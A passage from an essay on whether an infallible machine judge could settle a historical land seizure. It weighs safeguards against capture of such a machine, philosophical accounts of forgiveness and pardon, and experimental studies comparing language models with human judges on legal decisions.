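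The differences are mostly in speed and number. To capture a human judiciary, a government usually has to change laws and replace many people, often under press scrutiny, and some of the judges will resist. A controller could change a machine judge in every courtroom overnight, but the change can be easier to detect. An auditor with access could run last year's version and this year's on the same thousand cases and compare the results, a test nobody can run on a human judge before and after a minister tries to influence her. Whether a machine is easier to capture than a court therefore depends a great deal on who has access to it.

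### Testing the remedies

Public ownership would help reduce secrecy. Katyal describes how private contractors take over public decisions and then claim trade-secret protection for their methods, and a state that owned the machine could not easily make that excuse to its own parliament. In the village, however, the state is the accused. An independent public body with its own budget would be a better owner, although somebody would still have to appoint its members. If the model comes from abroad, a foreign company may control the updates even though the state owns the courthouse and the computers, and Hamilton argues that national governments struggle to hold multinational technology companies to account.

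Inspectable models, which DavidCooper also wanted, would let outsiders read the instructions and check that the version in court is the one the public approved. They would reveal less about what the machine will do because, as Matthias explains, people cannot read a neural network's knowledge from its internal numbers and have to infer it by testing. Winter argues that simulations can show a system's trade-offs even when its workings are obscure. A simulation that included customary landholders could have exposed the mistake about deeds. But inspecting the model would not stop a controller from ignoring its rulings.

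Anyone who wanted to control the verdicts of a panel of rival models would have to capture several machines, although somebody would still have to choose the panel. A panel could also reduce errors if the models make different ones. If three models each get 1% of two-sided disputes wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 300 cases in a million, compared with 10,000 for one model alone. If all three learned from the same archives and make the same mistakes, such as treating a missing deed as proof of no title, the figure goes back to 10,000. Models sometimes reach different verdicts on the same case, but this does not show that their mistakes are independent.

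Human review is the most common recommendation. *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) would leave the final decision in every case to human judges or legal professionals. That would rule out a final machine judge rather than make one safer. It may also be impractical. Matthias says of automated cancer diagnosis that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check each result. At an hour a case, checking a million rulings would occupy about 600 full-time reviewers for a year.

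Checking a sample takes much less work. A random 2% of the million cases would include about 400 from the group of customary landholders, and about 200 of those would be wrongly decided. A dozen reviewers could find that pattern in a year, as long as they recorded who the parties were and did not themselves believe that a missing deed proves a lack of title. They would still need the power to reopen the other cases, so the machine's rulings could no longer be completely final.

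An expiry date would end the machine's authority after, say, five years unless parliament or the villagers renewed it. This gives people the power of removal that Locke thought they should have, without letting anyone reverse individual rulings. But whoever votes on renewal could threaten the controller, who may then adjust the machine to please them. Dependence on the machine is the more serious problem. If it has replaced every judge and lawyer, as Kieffaber expects, the vote will be between the machine and no court at all. To preserve an alternative, the country would have to keep training human judges and giving them real cases, including many that the machine could decide more cheaply.

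## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine can absolve

Suppose the villagers keep the machine's controller in check, and the machine rules on the land and the compensation. It then adds, "The seizure is now settled." The rest of the award sets out which families may plough which fields, but it is harder to say what this last sentence changes.

Some sentences change the world rather than describe it, as when a registrar marries a couple by saying "I now pronounce you married." Philosophers call this a speech act, and it works only if the speaker is in the right position to perform it. Kahn, in *Third-Party Forgiveness*, remarks that he can say those words as often as he likes without marrying anyone, because he lacks the authority. A machine that never erred would be right if it reported that the state had paid everything it owes. To bar new claims or to forgive, it would also need authority,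 which accuracy doesn't supply.

### Blame and forgiveness without standing

In *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, Fritz and Miller argue that a person without standing can still blame someone but cannot forgive him. In their example, a married man named Emeko has had an affair, and his friend Zane blames him for it, although Zane has cheated on his own partner and never felt sorry. Emeko can fairly answer that Zane lacks the standing to blame him, but Zane has still blamed him. Later Emeko's wife, Kimiko, tells him that she cannot forgive him. After several whiskeys at a bar, he begs the bartender to say that he is forgiven, and the bartender replies, "Of course, buddy. I forgive you." Emeko is still not forgiven, even if the bartender means it.

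One explanation is that the two kinds of standing are different kinds of right. Standing to blame is a permission, and people can blame without permission. Standing to forgive is a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other, like a creditor's ability to cancel a debt. Someone who lacks this power cannot forgive. Fritz and Miller think this explains only half of the difference, because blame may sometimes carry a power too. When Kimiko reproaches Emeko, she may give him a new duty to explain himself. If she had also been unfaithful, her reproach might create no such duty, but it would still be blame. They conclude that forgiveness, unlike blame, has to change what people owe each other. If Kimiko says that she forgives Emeko but demands a new apology every morning, his friends will suspect that she hasn't forgiven him.

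A machine, like the bartender, has no standing to forgive. The state took no land from it, and it does not speak for anyone who lost land. It could pronounce the officials blameworthy, and that might be true and worth hearing. But if it said "I forgive you", the officials would still owe the descendants exactly what they owed before. A wise bartender might correctly judge that Emeko deserves forgiveness and still be unable to give it, and the same is true of a machine that judges the officials correctly.

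The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the view that forgiving is the use of a power. A victim can forgive someone who has died or has already made full amends, when no duties remain to cancel. Fritz and Miller limit their claim to central cases, in which the victim tells the wrongdoer that they are forgiven. The common view that forgiving means giving up resentment doesn't show that the machine can forgive either, because it presumably feels no resentment about the seizure. Even if it did, overcoming its own resentment would not remove the descendants' resentment.

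An accurate machine could also release some people by establishing facts that excuse them. If it shows that one official signed the orders with a gun at his head, the descendants may excuse him as soon as they believe it. Officials who signed willingly would not have this excuse.

### Could a machine qualify as a third party?

If only victims can forgive, a machine cannot absolve someone of a wrong done to another person. Some philosophers think this rule is too strict and allow certain other people to forgive, on conditions that a machine might conceivably meet.

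Closeness to the victim is one such condition. Kahn discusses Anne-Laure Arruebo, a customs inspector whom terrorists killed at a Paris café in November 2015. He thinks her parents can forgive the killers for the harm that the parents suffered and, because she is dead, may also be able to forgive on her behalf. If she had survived with paralysed legs, only she could have forgiven the harm to her. Kahn calls the right to forgive "semi-transferable" because it can pass only to people close to the victim. A machine would still be a stranger to a dead villager even if it had read every letter she wrote.

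Kahn's limit may be too strict, since people do let strangers make important decisions for them. Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Forgiving the Mote in Your Sister's Eye*, compares forgiving without standing to consenting on someone else's behalf, which fails unless delegation, or something like it, has given the speaker authority. So perhaps a villager could delegate her forgiveness. If she instructs the machine to tell the officials, once they confess, that she forgives them, the forgiveness seems to be hers, and the machine only delivers it. If she lets the machine decide whether to forgive them, it is much less clear that she has forgiven anyone, because she never made up her mind.

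Lippert-Rasmussen focuses mainly on hypocrisy, which he argues can deprive even a genuine victim of the standing to forgive. He imagines someone who has had an affair grandly forgiving her partner for neglecting her, then trying to end the conversation. A machine has no such history, but its controller may. If villagers burned down the land office in protest and a state-run machine announced that it forgave them, they could reasonably reply that the state should deal with its own wrong first.

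Other philosophers explain third-party forgiveness through solidarity. Black (2023), in *What Third-Party Forgiveness Has to Offer*, describes Alice MacLachlan's view that third parties can forgive if they are morally, emotionally and intellectually engaged with the experience and interests of someone directly involved. Black is especially interested in refusals to forgive. A woman may forgive a violent partner too quickly, partly because people expect women to be forgiving, and her friend's refusal to forgive him can affirm that she deserved better. Black cites psychological research in which third parties were less willing to forgive than victims, and argues that we could not take the friend's refusal seriously if she could never have forgiven him.

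A machine could engage with the descendants' experience intellectually. Whether it could do so emotionally is disputed, and sympathetic wording would not prove it. But solidarity is a bigger problem for a judge, because it means taking someone's side. If the machine sided with the descendants enough to forgive on their behalf, the occupants would have good reason to want another judge, even if the machine had feelings and never made a mistake.

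Black's argument also supports the usefulness of third-party forgiveness better than its existence. The friend could refuse to speak to the man, or help to have him prosecuted, without having any power to forgive him. Margaret Urban Walker, whose reply Black discusses, thinks that only victims can forgive because only they are left with the damage. Third parties have other work, such as affirming the rules, punishing offenders and vindicating victims. Courts already do much of this, and a machine judge might do it well. A public finding that the seizure was wrong could matter a great deal to the descendants, even though it would not amount to forgiveness.

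If Kahn is right, admitting the machine as a member of the community would not let it forgive on the community's behalf either. He accepts that a terrible crime can wrong the whole moral community, because it shows contempt for the rules that hold the community together. But he denies that any one member can forgive on behalf of all, just as no single citizen can offer someone the presidency of the United States. The village assembly might be able to, since some philosophers think that an organised group can forgive. Others disagree, arguing that a group cannot feel resentment. If the assembly voted to forgive, it could ask the machine to announce the result, but the forgiveness would be the assembly's. It would cover only the wrong to the village as a whole, so each family could keep its own grievance.

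Kahn admits that the requirement of standing comes from our customs, which could have been different. He imagines "shmorgiveness", which is the same as forgiveness except that anybody can do it. He would not adopt it, because a wrong damages the relationship between particular people, and an outsider's change of heart cannot repair that relationship. Even shmorgiveness involves overcoming resentment, so a machine without feelings could not do it.

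### Arendt and Derrida on forgiveness between persons

Hannah Arendt thought that people need forgiveness because they cannot undo what they have done. In Plough's *The Faculty of Forgiving* (2023), she calls this the "predicament of irreversibility" and pairs it with the uncertainty of the future, which people remedy by making promises. *On forgiveness*, an extract from her 1958 book *The Human Condition*, contrasts forgiveness with revenge, an automatic response that keeps both sides tied to the original wrong. Forgiveness frees them from it and "can never be predicted". Arendt also calls forgiveness "eminently personal", because people forgive what someone did for the sake of who that person is. Respect is enough for this, even without love or close acquaintance. But nobody can forgive himself, because we depend on other people to see who we are.

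The main attraction of Kieffaber's Judge.AI was its predictability. A machine that forgave every official whose remorse passed a fixed threshold would be predictable too, and officials could practise until they passed. Arendt would not call this forgiveness, because she held that forgiveness cannot be predicted. She probably exaggerates, since a child can often predict that a fond parent will forgive him, and the parent really does. Her argument that we forgive an act for the sake of the person who did it is harder to answer. Someone who forgives an official gives up a claim against him for his sake, and the machine has no claim to give up, however much information it has about him.

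Arendt does leave room for a court. She describes punishment as the alternative to forgiveness, though not its opposite, because both try to end something that could otherwise go on for ever. A machine with authority to punish the officials might therefore end the matter, in her sense, without forgiving anybody. Her kind of forgiveness also may not suit the seizure at all. She had in mind the everyday harm that people do unknowingly, and she excluded deliberate evil. Hunt, a scholar whose work the Hannah Arendt Center describes, reads her as offering a cure for the irreversibility of action, not of violence. If the officials knew what they were doing, even the villagers' own forgiveness may fall outside what Arendt meant.

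The French philosopher Jacques Derrida objected to governments using the language of forgiveness. In *To Forgive*, he suggests that only the wrongdoer can ask for forgiveness and only the victim can grant it, "one to one". Evans explains in *Derrida and Forgiveness* that, for Derrida, a third party turns this exchange into amnesty, reconciliation or reparation. French presidents with very different politics appealed to national unity when they granted amnesties after the German occupation and the Algerian War. Derrida saw political calculation in this, which he thought had nothing to do with forgiveness. He also recalled a woman who testified before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the body that investigated human rights violations under apartheid. "A commission or a government cannot forgive," she said, adding that only she could and that she was not ready.

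Derrida did not oppose reconciliation, but he wanted people to stop confusing it with forgiveness. His argument applies to a machine judge as much as to a president, because both are third parties. He also held that pure forgiveness forgives only the unforgivable and asks for nothing in return, not even thanks. Hardly anyone has ever met that standard, so it does little to distinguish machines from people. His remarks about power are more relevant. He thought the words "I forgive you" could be obscene when they assert the speaker's mastery over someone else, and he dreamed of a forgiveness without power. A machine with the final say over people's land and liberty seems unlikely to offer that.

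The cases are hardest when the victims have died or disappeared. Kahn would let close relatives forgive for them, while Derrida doubted that even the wife of a disappeared man could. The lack of anyone who can forgive doesn't give a machine the power to do so, though it may make using one look attractive.

### Who pardons when a machine pardons?

A president can pardon a thief without having been a victim of the theft, because the power to pardon comes with the office. Ordination similarly gives a Catholic priest the power to absolve, a power the Catholic chatbot Father Justin did not have. The objection that a machine lacks a victim's standing to forgive therefore does not apply to a pardon or an amnesty. A machine would need public authority to grant either, and the question is whether those who hold that authority could delegate it.

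Giving a machine the clerical work of pardoning is fairly easy to justify. When President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam War draft evaders in 1977, he described a class of offences without examining every case. If a machine had matched names to his description, the pardon would still have been Carter's. Automatic clearing of criminal records works in much the same way, with a legislature choosing the rule.

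The case is different if the machine chooses who deserves mercy. A president might sign each of its recommendations, but if he signs 10,000 of them unread, he is deciding little more than to trust the machine. He might instead announce in advance that its decisions will count as his pardons. That could make him the legal author of every pardon, much as a company is bound by its agent's contracts. He would be a more convincing author if he could withdraw the machine's authority and had to defend its choices in public. Without those conditions, the prisoners would go free, but nobody could say who had shown them mercy.

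A constitution could also give the power to pardon directly to the machine. The idea of a pardon does not obviously forbid this, since the power comes from the office and the law defines the office. But the machine would still need a standard. As Evans reports, Derrida describes clemency as a power above the law that the law contains. A machine that applied fixed criteria for mercy would in effect be administering another part of the sentencing law, while a machine without fixed criteria would have what Hart called scorer's discretion.

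Kant wanted to restrict pardons much further. He argued that a sovereign should pardon only crimes against himself, because pardoning a crime against someone else could do the victim an injustice. On that view, the state may not pardon the officials for what they did to the villagers, and it cannot delegate a power it does not have. Many legal systems ignore Kant's limit, and there are practical reasons to do so, such as freeing someone whose sentence has become cruel. But his worry is serious in the village case, because the state would be excusing its own officials.

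Using a machine might remove some bad motives for granting clemency. Derrida mentioned that President Bill Clinton granted clemency to Puerto Rican prisoners while his wife was running for the Senate in New York, which has many Puerto Rican voters. A machine has no personal interest in an election. But a government that is ashamed to grant its officials an amnesty could write generous criteria, let the machine apply them and then present the result as an impartial judgment.

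### Closure from above

The hope that a higher power could make people put a wrong behind them is very old. Krapp's *Amnesty* opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which the gods plan to make the bereaved "forgive and forget" the killing of their sons and brothers. Unlike the gods in the poem, who can change people's feelings directly, a modern authority can only influence them from outside.

Mbebe (2025), in *Ubuntu Does Not Require Forgiveness*, argues that South Africa's commission pressured victims to forgive. Its amnesty protected perpetrators from lawsuits as well as prosecution. A memorandum on the bill that created the commission was based on the assumptions that reconciliation depends on forgiveness and that people can forgive only when they know the whole truth. On this view, victims who forgave were helping the nation, and those who wanted trials or reparations were holding it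 back. Mbebe calls the result "imposed closure". A hearing may relieve a person's pain, but the commission in effect asked victims to give up their anger as a duty and on the nation's timetable.

The commission's chairman, the Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu, appealed to ubuntu, an African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mbebe thinks this appeal got ubuntu wrong. Drawing on the philosopher Mogobe Ramose, Mbebe argues that ubuntu requires wrongdoers to make restitution or accept punishment before they can regain their place in the community. Forgiveness often follows, but ubuntu does not require it.

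The commission's defenders describe its aim more gently. According to Doxtader (2002), in *Works of Faith, Faith of Works*, the commission held that reconciliation gives victims the opportunity to forgive. Victims can refuse an opportunity, as the witness whom Derrida quoted did. Mbebe relies mainly on laws, the commission's report and other scholars' criticism, which are good evidence of what the commission expected but cannot show how many victims felt pressured to forgive. *Speaking Truth to Reconciliation* describes studies from South Africa, Sierra Leone, Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia suggesting that testifying may heal some people, but finds as much evidence that it can reawaken trauma or a sense of injustice.

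An infallible machine could increase the pressure to forgive. Suppose it establishes everything that happened and adds, correctly, that the descendants have good reason to forgive. Anyone who stays angry will then look unreasonable as well as unhelpful. But many philosophers think that forgiveness resembles a gift, which a victim is always free to give but never has to, however good the reasons for it. AI tools that only help a truth commission sort its testimony would not create this pressure unless the commission also told victims how to respond.

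### Closure without forgiveness

Societies sometimes need a dispute to end whether or not anybody forgives. The occupant of a disputed field will not plant trees that take ten years to bear fruit if a court may award the field to someone else next spring. Legal time limits address this by ending claims after a set number of years. They are useful, but they do not show that the present arrangement is just.

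According to Jeremy Waldron's supersession thesis, a change in circumstances can make an ongoing injustice just. In his example, several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group wrongfully starts using another's hole, and then a drought dries up every hole but that one. The owners would now have a duty to share their water with groups that had never wronged them, so the intruders are entitled to drink there too. Their earlier use of the hole was still wrong, but their current use is no longer unjust.

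This offers a kind of closure that does not require forgiveness. The owners must share the water even if they resent the intruders for the rest of their lives.

The thesis supports only part of what the occupants might hope for. In Waldron's example, the intruders gain a right to share the water, not to keep the owners away from it. The argument also depends on there being no other water. If the state has good farmland standing empty ten miles away, it could move the occupants there at its own expense, and they would have less need for the village fields. Supersession would not necessarily cancel compensation for the years before circumstances changed. The thesis may also encourage people who take land to hold on to it until others depend on it. The occupants are innocent of that, but the state is not, since it created their need by settling them there, and it would be strange if this reduced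 what the state owes.

Waldron shows that an injustice can be superseded, but he doesn't settle whether this one has been. The machine could help by counting the households, measuring the empty land and predicting what each family would lose by moving, but someone would still have to set the standard.

### What the machine could close in the village

The table takes the questions inside "The seizure is now settled" one at a time and assumes that the machine never errs.

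| Question | Could the machine close it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened during the seizure? | Yes, as far as the evidence goes | Surviving evidence, and a way for the families to check its findings |
| Who may use the land now? | Yes | A standard on need and long occupation, and legal authority that binds outsiders |
| What does the state owe? | Yes | An agreed baseline for compensation |
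| Can anyone bring a new claim? | Yes, as a matter of law | A law that gives it the power to bar claims |
| Will the officials stand trial? | Yes, as a matter of law | A power of amnesty from an authority independent of the accused |
| Was the seizure wrong? | It can answer, but cannot make a wrong act right | A moral or legal standard |
| Do the descendants forgive? | No | Their own decisions |

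Even among people, the last question has no single answer. The seizure happened thirty years ago, so some people the state moved as children are still alive and can forgive the officials for what they suffered themselves. Those born later can forgive the harm that reached them, such as growing up poor in a city. On Kahn's view, they may also be able to forgive for parents who have died. The occupants took no part in the seizure, so they have nothing to be forgiven for unless they have done some separate wrong. According to Plough's *Forgiving the Unforgivable*, the French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch rejected the hope that victims' descendants could forgive murderers' descendants, because neither group was directly involved in the crime. A ceremony in which the villagers' grandchildren forgave the officials' grandchildren might do some good, but on his view it would not be forgiveness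 for the seizure.

The machine could replace its vague sentence with exact statements that the state has paid the compensation, that no court will reopen the boundary and that the surviving officials will not stand trial, if it has the authority to make the last two true. A woman who lost her home as a child could accept all of this and forgive the officials, while her brother could accept it and keep to the new boundary without ever forgiving them.

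## Experiments on how AI models decide cases

Before the villagers trust a machine with the seizure, they could test it on other cases. Researchers have done this with language models, often by repeating experiments first run on human judges. The experimenters almost always supply the facts, so the results show how a model applies a standard, but little about whether it could tell which of two grandmothers remembers the old boundary correctly.

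### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked American federal judges to each decide one of four versions of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The versions differed in whether an earlier ruling on the same point of law supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic.

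Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

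Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the judges, whom they count as 31. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of instruction but could not make the model decide more like the judges. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone, without weighing sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

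The sample of 31 judges is small. With about 16 judges for each defendant, a gap of 45 percent comes to roughly seven people. The GPT-4o results have a different weakness, because asking the model the same question many times is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than polling many judges. All the decisions also concern a single appeal.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture by Posner. He suggested that models behave like this because they learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, which may differ from what actually moves judges. The war crimes experiment fits this explanation well, because the judges' opinions left out the factor that seems to have influenced them most. A model that learned from such opinions would have had little chance to pick it up.

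It is less clear whether the human judges or GPT-4o judged better. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's view that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. That may be true in general, but this experiment seems to be poor evidence for it. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, so an unlikeable defendant would have had good reason to prefer GPT-4o, and going easier on a likeable war criminal does not obviously correct a bad rule.

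### Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a drier case, taken from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that study, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim arising from a car accident, which required them to choose which state's law applied. The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The choice of law determined whether a cap on damages applied, which affected how much money the victim could get.

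The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains what counted as a correct decision in the experiment. Under Wyoming's rule, courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a vaguer standard, which favours the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann assumed that this meant the state where both parties lived. They counted a decision as correct if it followed the rule in Wyoming cases or matched their assumption in South Dakota cases.

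Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 and several other models. The Czech magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' score could reflect fixed habits rather than guessing. The versions of the case are balanced, so a judge who always chose the law that gave the victim full compensation would be right in half of them, as would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident. The judges showed signs of both habits. In an early summary of the results, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. They later added that judges who were supposed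 to use South Dakota's standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

Posner and Saran warn that judges' departures from the law "may not always reflect true lawlessness". A judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. This explanation works for South Dakota but much less well for Wyoming, where the rule is clear and some judges still got it wrong. So some of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges probably reflects real mistakes, and some of it reflects disagreement about what South Dakota's standard requires.

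The Hacker News discussion also contains two reasonable criticisms. One reader objects that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks and save their own effort for questions without a clear answer. Another wonders whether GPT-5 was trained on the original study, which had been public for years and could have supplied the expected answers. However, several other models that might also have been trained on it did much worse.

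Even with these doubts, some models can apply a fairly simple legal rule, so it would be a mistake to object to machine judges on the ground that they cannot. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors, though some other models scored no better than the judges, and developers have since released stronger models. GPT-5 is close to the machine that never errs on this one question, yet Posner and Saran still end by asking whether such models are becoming "better than human judges or worse".

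The two experiments also give mixed evidence about human judges. The war crimes appeal supports the claim that people temper the law with sympathy and machines do not. But in the larger experiment, which used a car accident case, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, and anyone making the claim has to explain why.

### Law or justice, as instructed

Cases in which the rule and fairness conflict are a better way to study the difference. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six such experiments, which used short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

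The people balanced law and justice, but the models hardly did. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

In the village, for example, a woman might file her claim to a field one day late because a flood had closed the only bridge to town. A model would probably reject her claim if it were told to follow the law and accept it if it were told to do justice. Most human judges would feel some pull in both directions under either instruction. The person who writes the model's one-line instruction therefore decides her case and every similar one, however accurate the machine is.

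Katz and Zamir tried to make the models less rigid. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The models became somewhat less formalist when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding for themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people.

The finding about precedents seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's, since both studies tested GPT-4o and precedent strongly affected its decisions in the war crimes appeal. Precedent may have mattered more there because it was the main guide to an uncertain point of law, and a model needs precedents less when it already has a clear rule to follow. But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

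The models were also much more consistent than the people, who often gave different answers to the same case. Katz and Zamir call this variation "noise" and regard consistency as generally a virtue, though they also discuss its drawbacks. One possible drawback is losing the useful warning that disagreement among judges can provide. If half the judges in a country refuse to enforce a harsh deadline, the legislature will probably hear about it, but it might get no such warning if a machine enforced the deadline every time.

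All three models are now fairly old, and developers could train new ones to balance law and fairness more as people do. The developers would have to choose how much weight to give each. They could not find the right weight by measuring errors, because Katz and Zamir deliberately used cases with no single provably correct answer.

### Keeping a promise or paying to break it

Different models can also disagree when given the same facts and instructions. Rizner and Krzus (2025) tested this in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* using efficient breach, an old problem in contract law.

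Suppose a carpenter has agreed to make a table, and another customer offers him $3,000 more for the same week's work. The first customer would lose $2,000 if he backed out. He could pay her the $2,000 and keep $1,000, and she would be no worse off, at least in money. Some lawyers think he should do this, because they see a contract as only a choice between performing and paying, while others think he should keep his promise.

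Rizner and Krzus put cases like this to five AI systems and collected 158,388 answers. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Rizner reports that all five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so the differences were not simply due to arithmetic errors.

Small changes to the case also shifted the advice. The models recommended breach more often when the contract named a sum payable on breach, by 8.9 percentage points on average. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who seem to treat such a clause as permission. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. GPT-5's rate was already at its maximum and did not change.

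Rizner concludes that choosing a model means choosing between philosophies of contract. For a machine judge, that choice could amount to choosing the law. The study tested advice to clients, though, and a court that only had to award the first customer her $2,000 might reach the same result with either model. The choice matters more where the law leaves the judge free to decide, for instance, whether to order the carpenter to make the table. It would matter most for a machine that ruled in advance, like Kieffaber's Judge.AI. If the carpenter asked it whether he was allowed to take the better offer, the answer would almost always be yes with one model and no with another. An official could therefore change the country's contract law by replacing one model with the other, without amending any statute.

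Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, a company that sells legal software and issued the study as a working paper. Filevine could benefit if lawyers came to think of choosing an AI product as a serious legal decision, but the study's recommendations are fairly modest: lawyers should disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice on several systems, and parties who expect AI to decide their disputes should consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. The exact percentages will have changed with newer models, but better arithmetic won't necessarily remove the disagreement, because the tested models' calculations already matched.

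### What counts as reasonable

Courts often have to decide what counts as "reasonable". For example, a grocery store must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 such questions in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. About half of the people said what would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

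The models' answers mostly fell within the normal range of human answers but varied much less. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. Most models, for example, said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. Twelve copies of one model would therefore be a poor substitute for a jury, which has twelve people partly because they may see things differently.

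On some questions the typical answers were also far apart.

| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long may the government detain an immigrant before deportation? | 10 days | 90 days |
| How long may a defendant wait for a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| How long should a police traffic stop take? | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| How long may an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor? | 6 months | 12 months |
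| What share of profits should a car maker spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |
| How likely is a company liable for pollution to pollute again? | 50% | 30% |

Patel and colleagues think the models lean towards the government and perhaps towards corporations, but some of the answers may have a simpler explanation. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so the models may have been recalling that limit when the researchers wanted a judgement about what was reasonable. The question about pollution asks for a prediction, and an answer of 30% favours companies only if the true figure is higher. But repeating existing law could still favour the government, which wrote much of it. The villagers have particular reason to worry about this, because the state that took their land also made the rules about land.

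The models' answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The differences were small, and Patel and colleagues say more research is needed to confirm them. Participants spent under seven minutes on the whole survey, and the researchers told the models to give a number without reasoning. This is quite different from a jury's task after hearing two days of evidence about a particular spill. The study is better evidence about the assumptions models start from than about the verdicts they would reach after a trial.

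### Finding the missing term

In most of these experiments, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) avoids this problem by using real contracts. Arbel and Hoffman hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one that set out what should happen if some event occurred, and asked readers to work it out from the rest of the document. They could then check each answer against the original contract.

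Ordinary readers found the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers got 59% right and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract, the models' predictions changed to fit the new wording, which suggests the models were not just reproducing standard terms.

This is probably the strongest evidence for machine judges in these experiments, because the task has a clear measure of performance and the models did much better than the human readers. Courts also perform this task, since judges sometimes have to supply a term that the parties left out. But the models did worse when the parties had made an unusual bargain. They were right only about 60% of the time in those cases, although that still beat every group of human readers. If a machine's rulings were final, people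 who had deliberately made an unusual bargain would be the most likely to lose it.

Arbel and Hoffman argue that if models can recover a hidden term that the parties wrote, they can probably also predict many terms that the parties never wrote but would have written if they had thought about it. This seems plausible for a routine clause about late delivery. Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for terms that the parties left out because they disagreed. In such a case there may be no joint intention to discover, so the judge has to impose a term.

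Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, concluded that models' interpretations of legal texts are unstable and differ from human judgements. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, by contrast, differently trained models gave the same answer even when the prompt was reworded. The tasks were different, and models may be more consistent when the document contains good evidence of the answer. Instability is a sensible reason to test a system before using it, but a weak basis for a general objection to machine judges, because later models may not have the problem.

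Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that either side can challenge, not as the final decision. They suggest that parties use "Choice of Model" clauses to agree on a model in advance. Given Rizner and Krzus's results, the parties' lawyers might argue at length over that clause.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

When researchers have no hidden answer to compare with a model's decision, they need another way to score it, and the usual substitutes can mislead. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a sentencing study in *Justice Quarterly*, uses the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did.

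This is less impressive than it may sound, because a model can beat the judges just by being typical. If three judges give a burglar two, four and six years, the average sentence is four years, and the judges miss it by 16 months on average. A model that gave four and a half years would miss it by only six months. But if all three judges were too harsh on burglars, the model would be too harsh as well. A government that only wanted similar offenders to get similar sentences might still find such a model useful.

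In a test much like Volokh's persuasion test, Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers without knowing whether a model or another professor had written them. The professors preferred the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 76% of the time and those of its NotebookLM about 75%. This blind comparison is much better evidence than Unikowsky's trials. But the questions came from the teaching of contract law, and giving a student a helpful explanation differs from ruling between two parties.

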